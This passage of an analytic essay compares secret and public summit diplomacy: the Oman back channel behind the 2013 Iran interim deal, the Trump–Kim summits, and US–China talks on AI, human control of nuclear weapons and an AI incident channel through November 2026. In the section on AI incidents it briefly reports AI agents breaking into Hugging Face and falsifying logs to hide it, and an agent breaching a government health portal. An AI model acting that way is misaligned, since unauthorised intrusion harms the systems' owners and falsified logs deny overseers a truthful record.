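A leader can reduce the risk by preparing the public for a summit without a treaty. By June 1974 Stoessel thought Moscow would settle for a good atmosphere if necessary, and several smaller agreements were ready, including one that cut each country's ABM sites from two to one. Kissinger and Gromyko then agreed that a SALT treaty might run for ten years, which helped at Vladivostok. In 1988 the absence of a START treaty caused no crisis. Reagan and Gorbachev had the ratified INF Treaty to celebrate in Moscow, and Shultz and Shevardnadze signed an agreement there requiring each country to notify the other of missile launches.

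Lowering expectations for a summit weakens it as a deadline. If both leaders can be satisfied without a treaty, a government department that dislikes the terms can wait until the summit is over. In 1991, Bush instead withheld the summit until the treaty was nearly done. This protected him from making concessions to meet a date, but it worked only because Gorbachev wanted the meeting too.

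## The secret Oman channel to Iran and the Trump–Kim summits

In March 2018 Donald Trump agreed to meet the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, before officials had drafted anything for them to sign, whereas Bush in 1991 had waited for a nearly finished text. Barack Obama's envoys held secret talks with Iranian officials in Oman from 2012, and much of what they drafted went into the agreement that Iran and six powers reached in November 2013. Obama himself never met an Iranian president and spoke to one only once, by telephone.

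### The deadlock over enrichment

Only about 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are the isotope that fuels reactors and bombs, so engineers use centrifuges to enrich it. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. Uranium at 20 per cent has already been through most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Ignoring losses, reaching 20 per cent means removing 965 of the other atoms from every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, and going on to 90 per cent means removing only 27 more. Iran began enriching to 20 per cent in 2010, saying that it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

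Iran negotiated formally with the P5+1, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany. Eizenstat writes in *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal* that in Istanbul in January 2011, the Iranian delegation refused to discuss the nuclear programme until the six governments recognised Iran's right to enrich uranium and lifted all sanctions. The United States held that Iran could import enriched uranium but not produce it. The talks made no progress for two years, and Iran's chief negotiator, Saeed Jalili, filled sessions with speeches about historical wrongs.

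Meanwhile, both sides were adding pressure. William Burns, the American deputy secretary of state, later said that sanctions had halved Iran's oil exports and the value of its currency by early 2013 (Burns (2016), in *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations*). But by the end of 2012 Iran had enough enriched uranium for about six bombs, if it enriched the material further. Obama thought air strikes would delay Iran's nuclear programme by three years at most and drive it underground.

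### Oman and the meetings of 2012 and 2013

Sultan Qaboos of Oman was on good terms with both the American and Iranian governments. His diplomats had helped free three American hikers whom Iran arrested in 2009, which convinced Washington that he had influence in Tehran. In December 2011 Senator John Kerry met Qaboos, with the administration's consent, to discuss a secret channel. Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Salehi, favoured the idea, and the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, allowed it. Other Iranian decision-makers still disagreed, according to Salehi's account in Informed Comment (2015).

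The first meeting took place in Muscat in July 2012. Al-Monitor's *Salehi reveals new details of secret US, Iran back channel* (2015) reports that Salehi remembered Burns leading the American side, but that American sources place only Jake Sullivan, an aide to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, and Puneet Talwar of the National Security Council at these early sessions. The meeting soon stalled over enrichment. Sullivan then went to Mongolia to brief Clinton, using guarded language because anyone might have been listening. She decided to continue, according to The World's *In nuclear negotiations, diplomacy can be a slog* (2019), but the two sides did not meet again for months. Sullivan (2019), in *Recent Challenges and Triumphs in US Foreign Policy*, blamed mistrust going back to 1979, though Obama was also running for re-election that autumn.

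The formal talks resumed in Almaty, Kazakhstan, in February 2013. The Iranians would not meet the Americans separately there because they feared the press would find out. Talwar and Robert Einhorn, a State Department arms control adviser, flew from Almaty to Oman, where they joined Burns and Sullivan, according to Al-Monitor (2017). The secret team therefore included members of the formal delegation, as well as technical experts. Nixon, by contrast, had kept his SALT delegation out of Kissinger's talks with Dobrynin.

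In Muscat, Burns told Ali Asghar Khaji, the Iranian deputy foreign minister, that the United States could now accept some enrichment if Iran did enough to show that its programme was peaceful. Obama had concluded that Iran would never sign an agreement that banned all enrichment on its soil, according to Burns's memoir, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Biden CIA pick led secret 'back channel' negotiations for Iran deal*. Burns (2015) argued that nobody could "wish or bomb away" what Iranian engineers already knew, so the realistic aim was to limit and monitor their work.

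Khaji reacted badly when the Americans spoke of carrots and sticks, objecting that "Iranians are not donkeys!" He also wanted Washington to recognise a right to enrich uranium, which Burns refused. The difference between a right and a concession mattered because the United States could attach conditions to a concession and withdraw it if Iran cheated, whereas other countries could also claim a right. Still, the two governments were now arguing about the terms of enrichment rather than whether to allow it.

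### What Rouhani's election changed

Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June 2013 after promising to seek relief from sanctions through negotiation. Salehi says he told Rouhani about the secret talks only after the vote (Al-Monitor, 2015). That makes it hard to accept Eizenstat's claim that the 2012 meeting helped convince Rouhani, before he was president, that Washington was serious.

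Burns saw a large difference after Rouhani's election. The diplomats he had met in March had authority only to explore, but Rouhani's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, sent two deputies who could bargain, Abbas Araghchi and Majid Ravanchi. Sullivan was more cautious. In CSIS's *U.S. Grand Strategy in the Middle East*, he called the election "not irrelevant" but "not dispositive." Khamenei had approved the channel under Rouhani's hardline predecessor, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and still had the final say. The two views are compatible if Khamenei wanted sanctions relief all along but needed a president who could negotiate for it.

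The Americans proposed proceeding in two stages, starting with a short freeze. Burns thought a comprehensive agreement was impossible in a single step because neither side yet had reason to trust the other to keep its word. In September the Iranians asked for the release of all $18 billion of their frozen oil revenue, but the Americans offered at most $4 billion. In October, after two days in Muscat, the envoys had a draft. By then Wendy Sherman, who led the American delegation to the formal talks, had joined them.

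The formal talks probably could not have produced the same draft, because Obama had no private place to make an offer without Oman. If he had announced in Almaty that he would accept limited enrichment, Congress and Israel would have heard of the concession before Iran had offered anything for it. The Iranians had also refused even a side meeting there. Eizenstat writes that the other five powers already favoured accepting limited enrichment, although French accounts dispute this. The channel did more here than Kissinger's had in 1971, since Nixon could have given his offer to his own delegation.

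### France's objection

Washington began telling its allies about the channel only after Obama and Rouhani spoke by telephone on 27 September 2013. Associated Press' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013) reports that Obama told the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, on 30 September, but mentioned only the two meetings held that summer. Officials said they had promised to tell allies about substantive discussions, and that the March meeting was not substantive. This explanation is hard to defend if Eizenstat is right that Burns offered to accept enrichment in March.

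The other P5+1 governments learned of the talks next, but not necessarily their terms. Arefi (2013), in *How France and the United States Have Torn Each Other Apart*, reports that Paris still did not know the details when the six powers and Iran met in Geneva on 7 November. The American delegation arrived with its own text. A week later, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov confirmed that the six powers had not written a joint document and that Iran had accepted an American draft, according to Common Dreams (2013).

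Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, warned on French radio against a "fool's game". He objected partly to the heavy-water reactor that Iran was building at Arak, which could eventually produce plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. According to DW's *Nuclear talks break down* (2013), he also wanted to know whether Iran would reduce its 20 per cent enriched uranium to 5 per cent. A leaked summary of the draft gave him some grounds for concern. It barred Iran from activating Arak but did not stop all work there, and required Iran to make only "most" of its 20 per cent stock unusable.

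On 9 November, the six powers agreed on tougher wording, which Iran rejected. Lavrov complained that the amendments had reached his delegation as it was about to leave. Kerry, by then secretary of state, told reporters that the six had been united and that Iran "couldn't take it", according to WGBH (2013). Zarif asked on Twitter in response whether it was Iran that had "gutted over half of US draft".

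The French analyst François Géré thought his country's diplomats were annoyed at their exclusion and used Arak as a pretext. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group pointed out that Iran could not finish the reactor during a six-month interim deal. But France had taken a hard line on Iran since the mid-2000s, as Worldcrunch notes, so it would probably have objected to the draft however it learned of it. The final text also went further on Arak than the leaked summary, which suggests the objection had some merit. If French experts had seen the draft in October, the Americans could have raised the point before Iran accepted the wording. Instead, the two sides spent two more weeks renegotiating terms the Iranians thought were settled.

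### Israel and the Gulf states

Netanyahu called Rouhani a "wolf in sheep's clothing" at the United Nations the day after Obama briefed him. He later described the proposed agreement as the deal of the century for Iran. Burns wrote that secrecy fed "stab-in-the-back criticisms" from Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All three were within range of Iranian missiles, but none had a seat in the formal talks.

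Burns also said they were left out because opponents in Washington and Tehran might have stopped the effort at the start. Netanyahu's main complaint was that Iran would keep its centrifuges. An earlier briefing would not have resolved that complaint, and it would have given him more time to campaign against the offer. The secrecy probably lost Obama trust that he needed later, but he was unlikely to have won Israeli support for any agreement that allowed enrichment.

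### The interim deal

Burns and Sullivan returned to Geneva for the last rounds, staying in a different hotel from the delegation and using service lifts to avoid photographers. At about four in the morning on 24 November 2013, Iran and the six powers agreed to the Joint Plan of Action, which was to last six months.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Enrichment | None above 5 per cent |
| Stock of 20 per cent uranium | Dilute half and convert the rest to oxide |
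| Stock enriched to 5 per cent or less | No overall increase |
| Centrifuges | Start up no additional machines |
| Arak | No fuel, and no installation of remaining components |
| Inspection | Daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow |
| Relief from sanctions | $4.2 billion of frozen revenue in instalments; some trade sanctions suspended; no new nuclear sanctions |

American officials valued the sanctions relief at about $7 billion. The negotiators avoided the dispute over enrichment rights by writing that a final agreement would include a "mutually defined" enrichment programme. Rouhani could tell Iranians that the six powers had accepted enrichment, and Kerry could tell Congress that they had recognised no right to it. Leaders can use a phrase they know to be ambiguous without much harm if the practical limits are clear, as they were here. Both sides kept to the interim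 terms while they negotiated for another twenty months.

### The 2015 agreement and Congress

The secret channel had dealt with broad terms. The final agreement, which the six powers and Iran completed in Vienna on 14 July 2015, needed far more technical work, so the two governments brought in Salehi, a nuclear physicist who by then ran Iran's atomic agency, and the American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, also a physicist. The Americans wanted Iran to stay at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also agreed to rebuild the Arak reactor so that it would produce little plutonium. In return, the United Nations, the European Union and the United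 States lifted nuclear sanctions.

Obama treated the agreement as a political commitment. The Iranians had worried about this in Muscat in 2013 because Congress controlled many of the sanctions. Burns had assured them that the United States would keep its promises "scrupulously". In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders warning that the next president could revoke such an agreement.

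Congress then gave itself a vote on the deal through the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which Obama signed that May. Legislators had up to sixty days to decide whether to disapprove of the deal, and Obama could not lift congressional sanctions in the meantime. He could veto a resolution of disapproval, and opponents would then need two thirds of both houses to override him. This meant that 34 senators could protect the deal from an override, whereas a treaty would have needed 67 votes in favour if all 100 senators voted. In September, opponents fell two votes short of the 60 they needed to bring the resolution to a final Senate vote. All the Republican senators and four Democrats supported doing so, in a vote of 58 to 42.

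Obama had obeyed the law, and the nuclear agreement with Iran took effect in January 2016 although most senators opposed it. In May 2018 Trump withdrew from it and reimposed sanctions. He complained that it let Iran keep enriching uranium and did nothing about Iran's conduct in Syria and Yemen, and he cited Iranian nuclear files that Israel had obtained. International inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Putnam's idea of involuntary defection does not quite fit, because Trump chose to break a deal that Obama had kept. Still, a senator who had supported the agreement in 2015 would have found it harder to applaud the withdrawal.

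Burns had argued in 2016 that if the United States had walked away from the agreement the year before, it would have done so alone. When Trump withdrew, Britain, France and Germany stayed in, but many of their companies left Iran because they feared American penalties. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019 and resumed enrichment to 20 per cent in January 2021.

The agreement's secret origins probably contributed little to this. Trump attacked its terms, and Obama had more than a year and a half of acknowledged negotiations to build support for them but did not win over a single Republican senator. A wholly public process might have met the same partisan opposition, possibly before Iran had made any concessions for Obama to defend.

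### Oman's mediation in 2025 and 2026

Oman mediated again from April 2025, this time publicly. Trump demanded that Iran give up all enrichment, and Iran refused. Sullivan told the Harvard Kennedy School that Netanyahu used this standoff to persuade Trump that waiting was pointless. That June, while the talks were under way, Israel attacked Iran and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites.

American and Iranian officials held nuclear talks in Oman again in February 2026. A senior American official quoted in This is Beirut's *Senior Official in Trump Administration Details Postmortem for Failed Iran Nuclear Talks* said Iran had offered political wins but would not give up what it needed for a bomb. The Omani mediator, Badr Albusaidi, said Iran had agreed not to stockpile excess material, according to *How Close Were Iran Negotiations Before Trump Flipped the Table?* from the Libertarian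 Institute, an advocacy group. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

Pakistan brokered a 14-point memorandum in June (Mesazhi, *Omani dhe Irani diskutojnë mbi mundësitë diplomatike për të frenuar tensionet*), but disputes over carrying it out and renewed fighting undid it. In early November an Iranian official said that Iran and the United States were still far from a deal (Reuters, *Iran-US deal still out of reach despite diplomatic push, Iranian official says*, 2026). Later that month mediators reported deadlock over Iran's enriched uranium (Republic World, *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*). Araghchi, who had negotiated the secret draft of 2013 and was now foreign minister, asked what the point was of an agreement that might be violated two months later.

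### The Singapore statement

North Korea's nuclear weapons program was much further along than Iran's. By the end of 2017 it had carried out six nuclear tests and tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. On 8 March 2018 South Korean envoys told Trump that Kim wanted to meet him, and he accepted the same day. Officials had three months to prepare, but lost part of that time when Trump cancelled the meeting in May and revived it a week later. The American diplomat Sung Kim and the North Korean vice foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, were still working on a text in Singapore the day before the summit.

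Trump and Kim signed a joint statement there on 12 June. It had four points:

1. The two countries would establish new relations.
2. They would work together for a lasting peace on the Korean peninsula.
3. North Korea would "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula".
4. They would recover the remains of prisoners of war and missing soldiers, and immediately return those already identified.

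The statement did not mention inspectors or any specific weapon, site or date. The fourth point, on returning remains, was the only one either government could carry out without further negotiation, and in July North Korea handed over 55 boxes of remains.

The two governments disagreed about the third point within weeks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that "complete" included verification, and that sanctions would stay until North Korea had disarmed. After he visited Pyongyang in July, the North Korean foreign ministry called his demands "gangster-like" and argued that the statement put new relations and peace before denuclearisation. In December North Korea's state news agency added that "Korean Peninsula" also covered American nuclear threats to the North, which Washington had to remove first. The wording supports this reading at least as well as Pompeo's. North Korean diplomats had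 used the phrase for years, so American specialists knew what it could mean.

Trump also made a concession that was not in the text. At a press conference after the signing, he said he would stop joint military exercises with South Korea, calling them expensive and provocative. The South Korean government had to ask what he meant.

### Yongbyon and the failure at Hanoi

In August 2018 Pompeo appointed Stephen Biegun to lead the working-level talks. Biegun did not meet his eventual counterpart, Kim Hyok Chol, until January 2019, about six weeks before the second summit. They had only a few rounds of talks, in Pyongyang and then in Hanoi. American officials said the North Korean negotiators had no authority to discuss nuclear weapons in any detail. In a speech that January, Biegun acknowledged that the two governments had no shared definition of denuclearisation.

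Trump and Kim met in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February. Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, where North Korea produced its plutonium and enriched some of its uranium. Trump told reporters that Kim had wanted all sanctions lifted in return. That night the North Korean foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, denied this and said North Korea had asked for relief from only five of eleven UN resolutions, and only from the parts that hurt civilians.

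Both descriptions were partly true. Kim was asking for relief from fewer than half of the resolutions, but those five, from 2016 and 2017, contained most of the economically important sanctions, including bans on coal, seafood and textile exports. The older resolutions mainly targeted weapons.

The value of Yongbyon was just as disputed. Closing it would have ended North Korea's known plutonium production and slowed the growth of its arsenal. But American intelligence believed that the country was also enriching uranium elsewhere, and Kim would have kept all his existing warheads and missiles. Once the sanctions were lifted, Washington would have had little left to offer for those weapons. It could not easily have restored the sanctions, since China or Russia could have vetoed a new resolution.

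A smaller deal was conceivable. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, later wrote that Trump asked Kim whether he would accept a partial reduction in sanctions, and that Kim kept to his offer. The Iranian and American envoys of 2013 had faced a similar gap, between $18 billion and $4 billion. They had several weeks to close it, and they chose a form of relief that Washington could pay in instalments and stop if Iran cheated. Trump and Kim had no comparable proposal to consider, and they left without holding the planned lunch and signing ceremony.

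The leaders met briefly again that June at the border between the two Koreas and agreed to restart working-level talks. The talks took place in Stockholm in October and broke down within a day. North Korea resumed testing intercontinental missiles in 2022, after a pause of more than four years. Defenders of the summits point to this pause, but Kim had announced it in April 2018, before he met Trump.

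### Could only Kim decide?

The case for starting with the leaders was that negotiations between officials had repeatedly failed. In 1994 American and North Korean negotiators agreed to freeze plutonium production at Yongbyon, but the agreement collapsed in 2002 and 2003 after Washington accused the North of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. Six-country talks produced a promise of disarmament in 2005 but broke down over verification three years later. A limited deal in February 2012 lasted only weeks before North Korea announced a satellite launch. North Korean diplomats could not offer anything Kim had not approved, and might have endangered themselves by trying. On this view, waiting for officials to prepare a text would have delayed a summit indefinitely.

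The history supports the point about authority better than the conclusion drawn from it. The 1994 freeze owed a good deal to a conversation with a leader. Former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang that June and obtained a commitment from Kim's grandfather, Kim Il Sung. Diplomats then took four months to write the agreement, which stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. Trump could claim that Singapore was meant to start the same sequence. But the diplomats hardly met after Singapore, and the second summit took place before they had anything to submit to the leaders.

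Khamenei had about as much authority over Iran's nuclear programme as Kim had over North Korea's, and he never met an American official. In March 2013 his diplomats had no more power to bargain than Kim Hyok Chol did in 2019. By that autumn he had allowed a new team to negotiate, and Obama got an agreement without meeting Khamenei. Kim could have given his envoys similar authority, but he had reason not to, because Trump had suspended the military exercises at their first meeting and none of Trump's officials had been willing to offer as much.

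## US–China summit statements on AI, 2023 to 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Press reports had predicted a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads and in autonomous weapons such as drones, but neither government's readout contained one. A year later, Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons. In 2026, Xi and President Trump added a dialogue on AI and a line for reporting incidents.

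### Geneva and the talks around it

Jake Sullivan, by then Biden's national security adviser, did much of the preparation with Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat. Their one-to-one talks began in Vienna in May 2023, three months after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon and most high-level contact stopped. By August 2024 they had held four more rounds, in Malta, Washington, Bangkok and Beijing. These meetings were private but not secret, unlike the earlier talks with Iran in Oman, in which Sullivan had also taken part. The two governments often announced a meeting only once it was under way or over, then published short accounts of it. After the Bangkok round in January 2024, the White House said that talks on AI would follow in the spring.

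The delegations met in Geneva for one day, 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the Foreign Ministry's North American department led the Chinese one. Washington had said beforehand that it would not negotiate over its technology policies. By their own accounts, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese protested against American restrictions. They issued no joint statement. The Chinese account of Sullivan's talks in Beijing that August mentioned a second round "at an appropriate time", but none took place before Biden left office.

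Talks on nuclear arms control fared worse. American and Chinese officials held one round in Washington in November 2023, the first in nearly five years. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that it had suspended discussions about holding another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had no draft to disagree about, so they were not deadlocked. China has long refused to negotiate limits while its arsenal is much smaller than the American one, so it gave up little by suspending the talks. It had also broken off military talks in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan, and Biden used part of the Woodside summit to get them restored.

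### The sentence agreed at Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). According to the White House readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout used nearly the same wording, and both added that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The leaders signed nothing, so the agreement consists only of the two matching readouts, which officials must have coordinated beforehand.

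Neither government has published a record of that negotiation, but the idea plainly came from the United States. By 2022, the United States, Britain and France had each committed to human control of nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department arms control official, Paul Dean, said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. That September, at a conference in Seoul, about sixty governments endorsed a document on military AI that included a line on human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse it.

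Xi accepted a shorter version of the Seoul document's language in Lima two months later. The Seoul document called for human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use, a phrase that closely follows American policy since 2022. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have insisted on the narrower wording, or may have preferred to make the promise to the United States alone. Xi may also have wanted the promise on record before Trump returned to office.

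The summit probably mattered because the arms control officials who might have drafted such a sentence were no longer meeting, and in China a commitment about nuclear command needs the approval of Xi, who chairs the Central Military Commission. But Xi gave up little by agreeing, since neither government is known to have planned to let a machine decide. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and a month after Lima, Congress wrote a similar principle about human action into the annual defence act. The sentence therefore had no immediate effect, though it would make a later change of policy harder to defend.

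### What the Lima sentence leaves out

Biden and Xi did not define "human control". Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data, reports a 97 per cent chance that missiles are on their way, and recommends one of three responses. A leader with six minutes to choose still makes the decision, as the Lima statement requires. But the program has selected the evidence and the options, so an error could lead to nuclear war without anyone breaking the commitment.

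A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 shows why this earlier stage matters. Satellites signalled the launch of five American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. Petrov had no authority to use nuclear weapons, so a government could replace an officer like him with software and still keep to the Lima sentence. The American policy on "informing" decisions would arguably rule this out, but China has made no equivalent promise. The Pentagon believes that China is building the satellites and radars needed to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which would leave people less time to check a machine's output.

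The sentence does not cover conventional or cyber attacks on the other side's nuclear forces, which AI might carry out faster than people could follow. It also does not provide for verification. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to confirm that a person makes the decision, they would need access to command systems that are among the most closely guarded in both countries. Even with that access, either country could change its software after the inspectors left.

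### Beijing and New York, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first American president to do so since 2017. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman told reporters afterwards that Trump and Xi had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it (South China Morning Post, 2026). Fudan University (2026) argued that the visit had helped move AI into a "more pragmatic framework". Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure whether the new channels would deliver much. Their doubt had some basis, since Biden and Xi had agreed to much the same thing at Woodside and it had produced one meeting.

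The two governments soon had more specific problems to discuss, involving AI agents. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, describes both cases in *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

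On 20 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for trade talks at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to be a national security matter. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented the proposal as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty. Bessent told reporters that the two leading AI powers needed to move "from opaque to more transparency". Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said export controls on AI chips were not part of the discussion, although Beijing had been asking to reopen them.

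Chinese officials did not say whether they accepted the American proposal. Xinhua's report of the talks, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal. On 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry called the New York session the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

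That description omits the Geneva talks, where diplomats and security officials had led the delegations. Bessent and He now led the talks, and they met often and had direct access to their presidents. Within a week, AI was on a summit agenda after two years without progress. But neither man is responsible for AI safety or military command, and a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks, as the dispute over Taiwan had interrupted talks on nuclear weapons.

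### One agreement with two names

Trump lowered expectations before he met Xi in Washington. He said AI would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The two governments then published texts that differ mainly in what they call the technology (both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

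| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | Communication channel for SI incidents | Communication channel for AI incidents |

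Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced the two countries had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The Chinese text kept the ordinary term for AI.

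The difference in wording between the two texts looks less serious than the one over the word "missiles" that caused a dispute after Vladivostok. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses people in every field, so under a literal reading there might be no "SI incidents" to report through the channel yet. But Trump's officials use the term for AI in general. The texts otherwise match closely enough to suggest that officials negotiated them together.

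The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### What an incident channel would need

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In 1988, Shultz and Shevardnadze agreed to give notice of long-range missile launches, which were easy to define and which satellites could see. By contrast, a company whose AI agent has broken into a foreign network may not know for days, and its government may never find out unless the company reports it.

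Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. He thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face might meet Triolo's threshold if the victim were Chinese, but would not clearly meet Chan's.

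His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A government has good reason to report an accident, because the victim might otherwise take it for an attack, but no reason to report an attack it ordered. The channel can therefore help with deliberate attacks only when someone else is responsible. Bessent has suggested topics of this kind, including agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

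A government that reports how its system escaped may also reveal what the system can do, or a weakness that the other side could exploit. Triolo thought the channel might survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protected such information.

Installing a hotline is easier than ensuring that someone answers it. The 1963 hotline opened ten weeks after the agreement to create it. But on the day American forces shot down the balloon in 2023, the Pentagon asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. An AI channel would be easier to rely on if both governments had promised to reply within a set time, but neither published text contains such a promise.

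### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

The two presidents met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent had said on 10 November that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, which he expected to cover how to test advanced models before release. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). On the day of the meeting, before seeing Xi, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

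Afterwards Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that at least minimal guardrails were a good thing. Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that, when asked what they would be, he said the two men had not gone into definitions. In the Chinese readout, published as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the remarks on AI are Xi's alone. He said the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout records one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

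Bessent went much further on 20 November, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes a second version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA noted that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks.

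The first of Bessent's two versions covers "any" military decision. Read literally, it would affect weapons already in service, such as the guns on American warships that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each shot. It is hard to believe that Trump gave up that freedom in conversation and left his treasury secretary to announce it. The second version would barely restrict either military, because no government is known to plan on letting a machine start a major operation. AI could still choose the targets once a person had given the order.

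Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He supported the reported understanding for that reason, but it does not define those decisions. He said China's army wants AI partly to act faster than its opponents, and that every decision left to a person would slow it down.

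Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described but preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific promise. American and Soviet leaders also had oral understandings, but after Vladivostok each side had an aide-mémoire to cite against the other. If a Chinese drone swarm attacked without human approval, Washington could cite only Bessent's television interview as evidence of the promise. Beijing did publish the Lima sentence, though it covers much less.

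### The November dialogue and the Miami meeting

By 24 November there was no public report that the AI dialogue had met separately that month. The two governments may count the presidents' conversation as a meeting of the dialogue. When they announced the dialogue in September, The Korea Times took "the next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen summit. On that reading they kept their promise, but there is no sign that they compared testing methods, which Bessent had expected them to do. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. It is doubtful that the presidents had such a conversation, since they did not get as far as definitions.

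The incident channel was apparently not working either. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, in remarks quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After Shenzhen, neither Bessent nor China, in its readout, announced that the channel had opened. Two months is not a long delay for a system that first needs reporting rules in both countries, but the governments have not named the offices that will run it.

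Trump and Xi are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for it. The most useful result would be to put one of Bessent's sentences into both readouts, as Biden and Xi did with their statement at Lima, preferably with a definition of "major". They could also name contact points for the channel. But trade may take up most of the time. Bessent and He are responsible for both trade and AI, and the tariff truce will expire in early January, after a two-month extension from 10 November that the two governments agreed in September.

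### The three-power declaration on nuclear war

Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three issued a joint "peace declaration". They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", the line that Reagan and Gorbachev adopted at Geneva in 1985. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, they also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date.

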